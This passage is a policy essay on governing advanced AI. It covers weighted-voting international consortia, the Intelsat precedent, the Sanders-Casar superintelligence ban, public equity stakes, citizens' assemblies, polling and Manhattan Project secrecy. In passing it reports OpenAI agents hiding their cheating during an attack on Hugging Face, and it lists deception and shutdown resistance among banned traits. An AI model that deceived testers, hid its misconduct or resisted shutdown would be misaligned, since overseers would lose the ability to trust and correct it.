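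MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for the weights. In its simplest version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis. Two points determine a line, so two people who each know one point can find the secret together, but neither learns anything about it alone. With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders together could not unlock the model.

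This protects a stored model better than one in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run them, and half the computers would be on American soil. The rule would also let six allies unlock the model without the United States, which Washington might not accept. MacAskill suspects that Washington would reject the kill switches too. He offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

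### When the largest member can act alone

In weighted voting, a member can pass a measure alone if its share of the votes reaches the required majority, and can block one alone if the other members cannot reach that majority without it. The shares in this table are invented.

| Largest member's share | Simple majority (over 50%) | Two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Acts alone | Can only block: it needs another 11.7 points to act |
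| 40% | Needs partners, and the rest can outvote it | Can only block: the rest have 60% |
| 30% | Needs partners, and the rest can outvote it | Needs partners, and the rest can outvote it |

The United States would be in the position described in the first row. It could decide everyday matters by itself and veto any decision. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its goals, when to deploy a model, and whether to release the weights.

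Counting founders would protect the allies more than counting votes. The eight founders other than the United States would together have 15 per cent of the votes, far short of the third they would need to block a decision. If the treaty also counted founders, any four of them could block one, but the draft treaty counts only votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent of shares on sale and the project ignored those shares when it counted votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. Under the draft treaty, it could then take even major decisions alone. Any real treaty would need to include the count of founders and say how to treat shares that carry no vote.

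Forethought prefers fixed, weighted votes to the more familiar alternatives. If each person had a vote, a country could gain power by growing its population, and AGI might make that easy, especially if digital minds counted as citizens. If each country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American.

### A partnership without votes

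Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a looser partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He doubts that the United States would risk being outvoted, so the American government would make the decisions after informing and consulting its partners, who could object or leave. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and their level of access depends on how much they pay. That programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

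The partnership would begin with a pilot. Its members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one computing cluster and train one frontier model, then decide whether to pay for the next. If the pilot went well, chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers would then have a strong reason to join even without a ban on independent training.

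Belfield compares his plan with a private project and a national project on seven qualities. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility with rivals and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

His better argument is that deep secrecy would be harder to maintain with several governments involved. Partners who share a computing cluster have to tell one another when a training run will start, how long it will last and how much computing power it will use. A president could not easily hide a run from them, or persuade them all to join a surprise attack. The project might still keep the details from the public. Some of the information the partners share, with sensitive parts removed, could also reassure China.

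An ally's threat to leave is a weak check on the United States once the project has succeeded. An ally that leaves before the first large training run takes money, staff and perhaps chip supplies with it, but one that leaves after the United States has AGI may lose more than the United States does.

### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

MacAskill takes much of his design from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar recount its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

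The United States could have built the satellite communications system alone. It had a large technical lead, and COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 law, had already ordered the first satellite before other countries signed an agreement. But the US government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a system that reached developing countries. The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve those countries. A global system also needed foreign ground stations and international agreement on radio frequencies. The talks took only two years because few countries took part and they left the hardest questions for later.

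Under the 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member owned the satellites and held votes in proportion to its contribution to their cost. Negotiators had set these shares by expected use, which they estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States made the most calls, so it began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent.

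On 14 kinds of decision, however, a proposal needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points together, so the Americans needed at least one European partner. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 points, so Europe could delay them but not block them indefinitely. In practice, according to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously.

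American dominance declined under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. Votes still followed use, but no board member could cast more than 40 per cent of them, according to *Article IX*, a copy of the voting rules from Japan's space agency, JAXA. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. The United States could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second. COMSAT also lost its role as manager. According to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the Americans had wanted Intelsat to have a world monopoly, while most European countries and Japan wanted to allow regional systems that would bring business to their own electronics companies. The new agreement gave members a procedure for setting up such systems.

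Intelsat then lost some of its business to domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules required it to charge every country the same prices, poor countries paid less too. After the Cold War, the US government cared less about using cheap satellite calls to win friends abroad. Rich countries withdrew their support, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

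The United States had accepted a weaker position later in return for speed and control over early choices, such as the type of satellite. Everyone expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. A lead in AGI might grow instead, and a promise to renegotiate would mean little if one member could dominate the others by then.

### CERN and other precedents

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a more familiar model for shared AI research. Its members pool money for machines that none of them would build alone, and each has one vote. But CERN does no military work and publishes its results, which Belfield thinks makes it a poor guide to a technology that spies would want to steal. Intelsat is a closer match because its technology had both commercial and strategic value, but it offers little evidence about sharing military secrets because armed forces sent their classified messages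 over separate satellites.

Weighted voting is well established in organisations that handle money. At the International Monetary Fund, changes to the rules need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States is the only country that can block them alone. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relies partly on conversations with language models, finds that security organisations more often require unanimity. Its example of the International Seabed Authority suggests why MacAskill gives the United States so many votes: the authority, which governs deep-sea mining, did not adopt weighted voting, and the United States never joined.

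| Feature of MacAskill's plan | Closest precedent | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes, with wider support for major decisions | Intelsat, the IMF | Whether the largest member would accept defeat on a matter of national survival |
| Few founders and temporary terms | Intelsat | Whether a member whose lead had grown would renegotiate |
| No frontier training outside the project | Intelsat's early rule against regional systems | Whether members could detect secret training |
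| Private contractors | Intelsat, the F-35 | Whether a board of governments could supervise AI companies |
| Kill switches and divided weights | Existing cryptography, but nothing in Intelsat | Whether they would stop a member that seized the computers |

The plan's legal and financial parts have a better record than the parts that would matter most if a member tried to seize control.

### Leaks and sabotage

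Every partner country adds people who could steal the model's weights or damage the machines. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Belfield replies that several Americans also spied on the project, and that the United States already trusts its Five Eyes partners with some of its most sensitive intelligence. He would keep all the computing clusters on American soil, under American security agencies.

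That would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also remove the data centres and kill switches that give MacAskill's founders physical leverage over the project. An enemy who gained control of one of those switches, however, might be able to shut down the work. A coalition would have to accept some extra risk of theft or sabotage in return for checks that do not depend on American goodwill.

### Outsiders and voters

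More than 7 billion people live outside the nine founding countries. MacAskill admits that his plan is unjust to them, but defends it as perhaps the only kind of international control that the United States would accept. Forethought adds that replacing one ruler with a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while extending representation from there to everyone multiplies it by far less. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

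The first argument is based on multiples rather than numbers of people, so it makes leaving out most of humanity look like a small loss. The survey is a reason to be cautious about which governments to admit, though it doesn't show how they would vote on AI.

The benefits for outsiders would bring them little influence. If every country qualified for the free equity, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9 per cent of the total. A seat on the board requires an investment of more than 1 per cent. Members would also decide which outsiders were in good standing. If the project had a decisive strategic advantage, no outsider could make it keep its promise to respect their sovereignty.

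Citizens of member countries would have less control over a shared project than over a national one. A Canadian who disliked a decision could help vote out the government in Ottawa, but Canada might have only about 2 per cent of the votes on the board. Belfield expects the project's expense to start public debates in several countries, unlike the Manhattan Project's secret spending. With nine legislatures asking questions, one may well discover what the others miss. However, governments that share secrets usually promise not to pass them on without permission, so a minister might know of a problem and be unable to tell parliament.

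### Whether the United States would share

The United States has gone back on nuclear cooperation before. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no say in its decisions and could not get access to the bomb after the war. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 also excluded citizens of allied countries.

MacAskill thinks the United States could still gain enough to join. Partners would share the cost, supply skilled researchers and give American buyers priority for chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets or build a rival project. He adds that the threats need not be very credible, since Washington would give up so little under his plan. His argument is strongest if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, because they would then give up more to secure their supplies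 and other countries would take greater risks to avoid being left behind. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as something closer to electricity or the internet.

The allies have more leverage than Europe had in the 1960s, when it considered building its own satellite system but found its technology was not good enough. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot currently replace. But Japan and South Korea depend on American forces for their defence, and Belfield doubts that the allies could easily go ahead without the United States. Their leverage may also be temporary. Forethought notes that the United States could stop depending on foreign suppliers once it owns enough chips to develop AGI, so the allies would need to secure their votes and kill switches before then.

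## The case for public consent first and public ownership

A fifth group holds that a company or government needs the public's agreement before it begins work that might harm everyone. The four earlier positions mostly concern who should run or supervise a project that somebody has already decided to build, and this group objects to that starting point. Some of its members add that the public should own any project it agrees to.

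A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), which would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres, quotes two earlier statements of this view. A 2023 open letter states that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". A later appeal by AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

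### Why oversight may come too late

An inspector who arrives after a project has begun can improve how it runs but will find it much harder to question whether it should exist. By then investors have put in money, staff hold shares, and the developer has signed contracts for years of computing power, as Anthropic has. Harm can also come before anyone outside the project has had a chance to object. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test.

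Supporters of public consent must mean a collective decision, made through an election, a law or a referendum, in which a majority accepts a risk on behalf of people who voted against it. If each person could refuse, as patients can in medicine, one person could stop any project. Democracies regularly make such collective decisions, for instance when they build nuclear power stations.

Consent is harder to obtain from foreigners, who share the risk but have no vote. Senator Bernie Sanders said in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." Congress, however, represents only Americans. A ban needs foreign agreement less than a development project does, because it exposes foreigners to no new danger from American laboratories, though it might deprive them of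 useful medicines.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would ban

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, give two definitions of superintelligence. Nobody could develop or deploy a system that met either one:

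- The system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- The system is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition sets a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. A system that only matches people is closer to AGI, so the bill would ban AGI too. Officials who read "a broad range" loosely might decide that some existing models already qualify.

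The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack. Under a strict reading, the ban could therefore cover models that companies use today, but Casar says he does not want to pause all AI.

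A new cabinet department, with a board of scientific advisers, would have to draw these lines. Advanced development would stop until the department was working and had issued its rules. After that, a company would have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. The department would monitor frontier systems from development onwards, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

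The Sanders-Casar bill requires the developer to ask permission first. This reverses the burden of proof in the FRONTIER Act, under which an official must show an imminent catastrophe before stopping anything. The bill also goes much further than Amodei's waiting periods between generations of models.

The bill is weaker on consent than its sponsors imply. The pause would end when the department had rules in place, whether or not the public had come to support advanced AI. The ban would be permanent, so Congress would have to repeal it if the public changed its mind. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a president with that view could appoint a department head who approved almost everything.

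In their announcement, Sanders and Casar also cite promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and say that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. This criticism was unfair to OpenAI, which had voluntarily suspended some of its training in August.

The bill is unlikely to become law while Trump can veto it. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. He told Roll Call that he preferred a more measured approach.

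### Building the ability to halt

A ban is of little use if officials can't tell who is breaking it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, argue that governments should prepare in advance for a coordinated halt. Most of the measures they propose concern chips, because few factories can make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments would record where new chips go, require owners to keep them where inspectors can visit, and check what they are running. Governments would also need ways to stop dangerous models and research from spreading.

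People who think today's AI is safe also have a reason to support preparing for a halt, since preparing is a much smaller burden than halting. If they turn out to be wrong, a government that already knows where the chips are could act in days, while one that only then starts counting them may need years to find them all.

The preparations would have to become more intrusive over time. As researchers find more efficient methods, they need fewer chips to train the same model, so a limit that is safe this year may be too loose in three years. A draft treaty the same institute published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's plan, and would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors with such broad powers could also favour some developers over others.

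Critics of the bill ask why America should stop if China does not. Casar replied that companies in other industries do not get to set their own limits based on the risks they are willing to take. That is a good answer to companies that want voluntary rules, but it does not address China. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on either.

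Whether one country should pause alone depends largely on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If nobody can, winning the race would be no better for China than for anyone else, and an American pause would at least remove the nearest danger. If somebody can, an American pause might give China a decisive advantage. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, a two-year pause would probably use it up unless export controls slowed China a great deal. A government unsure whether superintelligence can be controlled could build the ability to halt development now, then use it when Beijing agreed to halt too. Representative Ro Khanna has called for such an agreement to begin with basic inspections and safety standards.

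### A share of the profit and a share of control

In June 2026 Sanders separately proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund that would hold shares for citizens. AI companies would pay a one-time levy of 50 per cent in voting shares, which would come with board seats and the power to block decisions. The plan is much milder than the outright nationalisation Ackerman wants, but far more ambitious than the 5 per cent government stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed.

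Citizens can tell little about how much control they would have from the size of a stake. The stakes in Intel, Volkswagen and US Steel listed in the table already exist.

| Arrangement | Public share of profit | Public share of control |
|---|---|---|
| US government and Intel | About 10% | No board seat, and a promise to vote with the board on most matters |
| Lower Saxony and Volkswagen | About 12% | 20% of votes, enough to block major decisions |
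| US government and US Steel | None | A "golden share" with a veto over matters such as moving the head office |
| Reported OpenAI stake | 5% | Depends on terms still under discussion |
| Sanders's levy | Up to half | Votes, board seats and power to block decisions |

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) report in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the government's stake in Intel is worth five times its purchase price. But citizens cannot use that stake to change what Intel makes.

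Even a large stake can carry little influence. If the public received half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would have half the profits, but the founders' special share would leave it with just under 25 per cent of the votes on general matters. Sanders's proposed power to block decisions would have to override that arrangement, or the founders could always outvote the public.

A public director with blocking power could stop a company from training a model, but could not make it study safety instead unless other directors agreed.

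Ownership on this scale would give the government conflicting roles, because it should stop a dangerous model as a regulator but would lose money as an owner by doing so. If the public owned half of a $2 trillion company, each American's share would be worth about $3,000. A halt that cut the company's value by a fifth would reduce that share by about $600. Sanders supports both the levy and the ban on superintelligence, but the levy would give voters a financial reason to oppose the ban.

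Oil drilling provides a precedent. The federal Minerals Management Service both collected revenue from offshore wells and policed their safety. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the Interior Department broke up the agency to separate the two jobs.

The government's third role is as a customer. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had no vote on the company's board. If the government had held the shares Sanders proposed, officials loyal to the president might have voted to accept the Pentagon's terms.

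Opponents of the levy fear that politicians would use it to seize the companies. Such powers can become personal. US Steel's charter, for example, lets Trump himself exercise the vetoes attached to the government's share while he is president. Wilkins and Tucker, who favour public ownership, concede that the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than two dozen companies with almost no public debate.

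Congress could put the shares in a separate fund, give its directors fixed terms, and forbid the president to instruct them. That would help, but only as far as the courts protected those directors from dismissal. The companies would probably also challenge both the levy and Ackerman's plan in court as confiscation without compensation.

### Asking citizens directly

A citizens' assembly is a way to learn what citizens want from AI, because its members consider that subject alone. Shares and seats in Congress do not reveal this, since voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of subjects. Organisers draw the assembly's members by lottery, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members hear experts who disagree, discuss the matter in small groups over several weekends, and vote on recommendations.

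Such assemblies are one answer to the objection that the public knows too little. Dahl himself proposed a similar body in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study a single issue for about a year. These citizens could decide how much risk of disaster is acceptable and leave specialists to report whether a project meets that standard, since they could not establish for themselves whether a model was deceiving its testers.

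The effect of a citizens' assembly's recommendations depends on promises made beforehand. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters ended it in a 2018 referendum, with 66 per cent in favour. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened a number of them.

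Aviv Ovadya and colleagues developed the Democracy Levels framework to describe this difference for AI. It ranks arrangements by how much power an authority, such as an AI company, has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company |
| 1 | Informs the company's decision | The company |
| 2 | Works out specific proposals or options | The company |
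| 3 | Makes binding decisions on questions the company refers to it | The public, on those questions |
| 4 | Also decides which questions to take up | The public, including over the agenda |
| 5 | Also sets the rules of the process itself | The public, including over how it decides |

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one of the best-known exercises, called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on one another's. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, chose the statements with support across different opinion groups, and reworded them as principles. Anthropic then trained one experimental model on the public's principles and another on its own.

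About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on it did about as well on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias.

Anthropic kept the final decision. It chose the subject, helped edit the answers, and did not have to use the results in any product. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its commercial Claude models. The exercise reached level 1 for those products. It came closer to level 2 for the experimental model, because the public's proposals supplied most of the content.

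The framework applies to one kind of decision at a time. A company could be at level 5 on how its chatbot talks, giving citizens full control, and at level 0 on whether to build a more powerful model. People who want consent first care most about whether to build the model, and no leading developer has put that decision to a binding public process.

### What polls and elections show about consent

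Polls are the only regular evidence of what millions of people think about AI. In an online survey of 8,559 people on 22–25 January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other. Asked about AI's long-term effect on society, 18 per cent of respondents were optimistic, 39 per cent pessimistic and 29 per cent not sure. Only 17 per cent thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly beneficial. On 30 March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

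In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults more directly about consent. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever do so. Five per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a ban. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI under strict conditions with people who never would.

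The midterm elections of November 2026 seemed to offer a stronger test. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls of thousands of voters, most of whom thought AI did more harm than good. Data centres were a major factor for over half of them. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, and 76 per cent would oppose a new one in their community. American networks usually share an exit poll, so these reports may not be independent.

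By contrast, Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster at Cygnal, found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Both results can be right. A voter may call data centres a major factor and still name the cost of living when asked what mattered most, and some voters who dislike data centres may not think of them as part of "AI". Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

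Voters had a more direct say in 41 local ballot contests over data centres. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a proposal to require reviews.

Even these votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks about superintelligence. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent the price of water and electricity. Only 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI or its makers. Many who voted against a data centre might have accepted the same one elsewhere.

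Polls can refute a claim that the public has agreed. If a developer said Americans had accepted its plans, it would have to explain why so few of them expect to benefit. But answering a poll is not giving consent, because people answer within seconds, often without having heard the other side, and nothing happens as a result of their answers.

Public opinion can also change before a project is finished. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 in which 44 per cent of people supported building data centres and 42 per cent opposed it. The August 2026 survey asked about people's own communities, which usually makes them more hostile, so the two are not strictly comparable. But a developer that had won a close referendum in 2025 might well have lost a second one a year later, with the project half built. A law that required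 consent would have to specify how often a project must renew it, and what happens to the model if the public then refuses.

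## Whether secrecy keeps out rivals or overseers

Even if the public had approved a project, its leaders would want to hide some of the work from foreign rivals. Supporters of such secrecy usually assume that lawful overseers can still learn the information being kept from enemies. The Manhattan Project is a good test of that assumption because historians can now compare what American legislators knew about the atomic bomb with what Soviet intelligence knew.

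In March 1942 President Roosevelt wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, approving an army-led effort to build the atomic bomb and asking for "absolute secrecy". According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, a selection of the archival papers behind his history of nuclear secrecy, officials came to read this as an order to hide even the fact that there was a secret. As a result, they kept the project secret from most of Congress as well as from Germany and Japan.

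### Two billion dollars without a debate

At the end of 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that the bomb would cost $400 million. He warned that defending the request before a congressional appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and wanted Congress to give the president a sum to spend at his discretion. Bush also feared that no such committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction (Wellerstein, 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*).

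At first officials funded the atomic bomb from other parts of the army's budget. When they needed more money in 1944, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the congressional reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how one senator was phoned an hour before the meeting and instructed not to tell his staff where he was going. Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the debates in both houses and found that nobody had questioned the item.

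By then the project had outgrown Bush's estimate. It had spent about $430 million by the end of January 1944, before Stimson briefed any of the seven leaders, according to monthly accounts from an official history that a reader posted beneath *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). The total reached $1.7 billion by the end of July 1945 and $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. Hardly anyone in Congress was in a position to ask whether the overrun came from waste or from the difficulty of estimating the cost of factories nobody had built before.

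The Manhattan Project's leaders deliberately kept overseers out, only partly because they feared leaks. Wellerstein finds that they feared Congress more than Germany in one respect, because German knowledge of the bomb probably couldn't stop the project, but legislators could cut its funding or force a public debate.

They had some reason to worry about leaks too. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, once caught one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

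### Who knew about the bomb

At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945. According to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's book, Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of the staff knew they were working on an atomic weapon. About the same share of Congress, seven of 531 members, had received an official briefing.

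| Who | When they learned | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt's inner circle, including Stimson, Bush and Vice-President Henry Wallace | By October 1941 | The purpose of the research, and later its cost and progress |
| Seven congressional leaders | February and June 1944 | That the army was building an atomic bomb and wanted hidden money for it |
| Other members of Congress | Mostly 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima attack | That they had voted money for "expediting production", though some had heard rumours |
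| Harry Truman | June 1943 as a senator, April 1945 as president | At first only that a plant in Washington State had a secret purpose, later the whole project |
| About 99 per cent of the workforce | Mostly 6 August 1945 | Their own tasks |
| Soviet intelligence | From 1941 in Britain, from 1944 in the United States | How the factories worked, and by June 1945 the design of the plutonium bomb |

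Truman came across the project while leading a Senate inquiry into wartime waste. On 17 June 1943 Stimson telephoned and asked him not to investigate the plant in Washington State. In a transcript reproduced in the blog post *Truman* (2005), Stimson claimed to be one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about it, which was a great exaggeration. Truman agreed to stop asking. This call is hard to reconcile with OSTI's *Harry Truman*, which states that he did not know the project existed until Roosevelt died. Wellerstein thinks Truman worked out roughly what the project was for and leaked it to a constituent.

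Truman still knew very little about the atomic bomb when he became president on 12 April 1945. Roosevelt had told Wallace about it but not Truman, who replaced Wallace as vice-president that January. Stimson mentioned it soon after Truman took office, but waited until 25 April to brief him fully. Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, were in no hurry because the important choices had already been made, according to Time's *Crossing the Moral Threshold*.

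Wellerstein doubts that Truman ever received a detailed account of how the army would use the bomb. He told the American Institute of Physics that he was persuaded by Truman's journal from the Potsdam conference, in which Truman wrote that the target would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children, even though the target was a city. On 10 August, after the second bombing, Truman ordered the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his express approval. Until then, he had full legal authority over the project but had mostly let it run on decisions made before he took office.

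Legislators who knew the army was hiding something could at least complain. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who paid his own way to inspect military sites, grew suspicious of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the army would not let him in. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard a barrel of the new substance could destroy Berlin. He threatened to oppose the budget and repeat the rumours in public. Stimson still refused to explain, but officials eventually let Engel and a few colleagues tour the plant.

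That same winter, seven visiting Indian scientists asked to see Oak Ridge. Groves's security officers searched for a leak, but the visitors insisted they had deduced what the Americans were doing. Secrecy hindered legislators without scientific training more than it hindered foreign physicists.

### The spies nobody caught

The project's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, about 100 of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most leaks came from carelessness. In 1943 officers investigated several clergymen in the South whose sermons mentioned the energy in uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

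*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that security staff at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, listened to telephone calls and read the mail but caught no spies. Klaus Fuchs had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941, when he worked on Britain's bomb research. He moved to the United States in December 1943 and to Los Alamos in August 1944. In February and June 1945 he gave a courier descriptions of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he first approached Soviet intelligence, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also supplied information from Los Alamos. Because the Soviet Union had several independent sources, its scientists could check one report against another.

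When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed. Shapin thinks Stalin probably already knew about it from Fuchs. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium design. Spying probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two, though the Soviets still had to find uranium and build their own factories.

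Secrecy worked better against the wartime enemies. Neither Germany nor Japan is known to have penetrated the project, and Japan did not expect the attack on Hiroshima. But both countries were fairly easy to keep out. The German army had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany had few sympathisers among the project's scientists, many of whom were refugees from Nazism.

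By 1944, hiding the project from Congress may still have helped to hide it from Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union already knew about it. Stimson knew that the Soviets were spying, but he wrote in his diary at the end of that year that they had not yet learned anything important. By then the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs had been at Los Alamos for more than four months.

Something similar happened after the war with Venona, an American programme that decrypted messages between Soviet spies and Moscow. According to Shapin, officials thought Venona too secret to tell Truman about, but Soviet agents had already reported it to Moscow.

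### Dissent inside the compartments

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted researchers to know only what their own work required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him that the science would suffer unless senior researchers could discuss one another's problems, and held regular meetings for them. Groves allowed this exception to get a bomb sooner, and it did little for people who doubted whether to use one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos in late 1944 after hearing that Germany had no bomb programme to fear, recalled having to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

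In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators, to advise Truman on the bomb. Four physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised the committee. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. On 11 June seven of them, led by James Franck, completed the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. They also argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries.

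Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson, and it is unclear whether Stimson ever read it. The idea of a demonstration still reached the committee, whose four physicists considered the alternatives and replied on 16 June that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. The committee kept to its advice.

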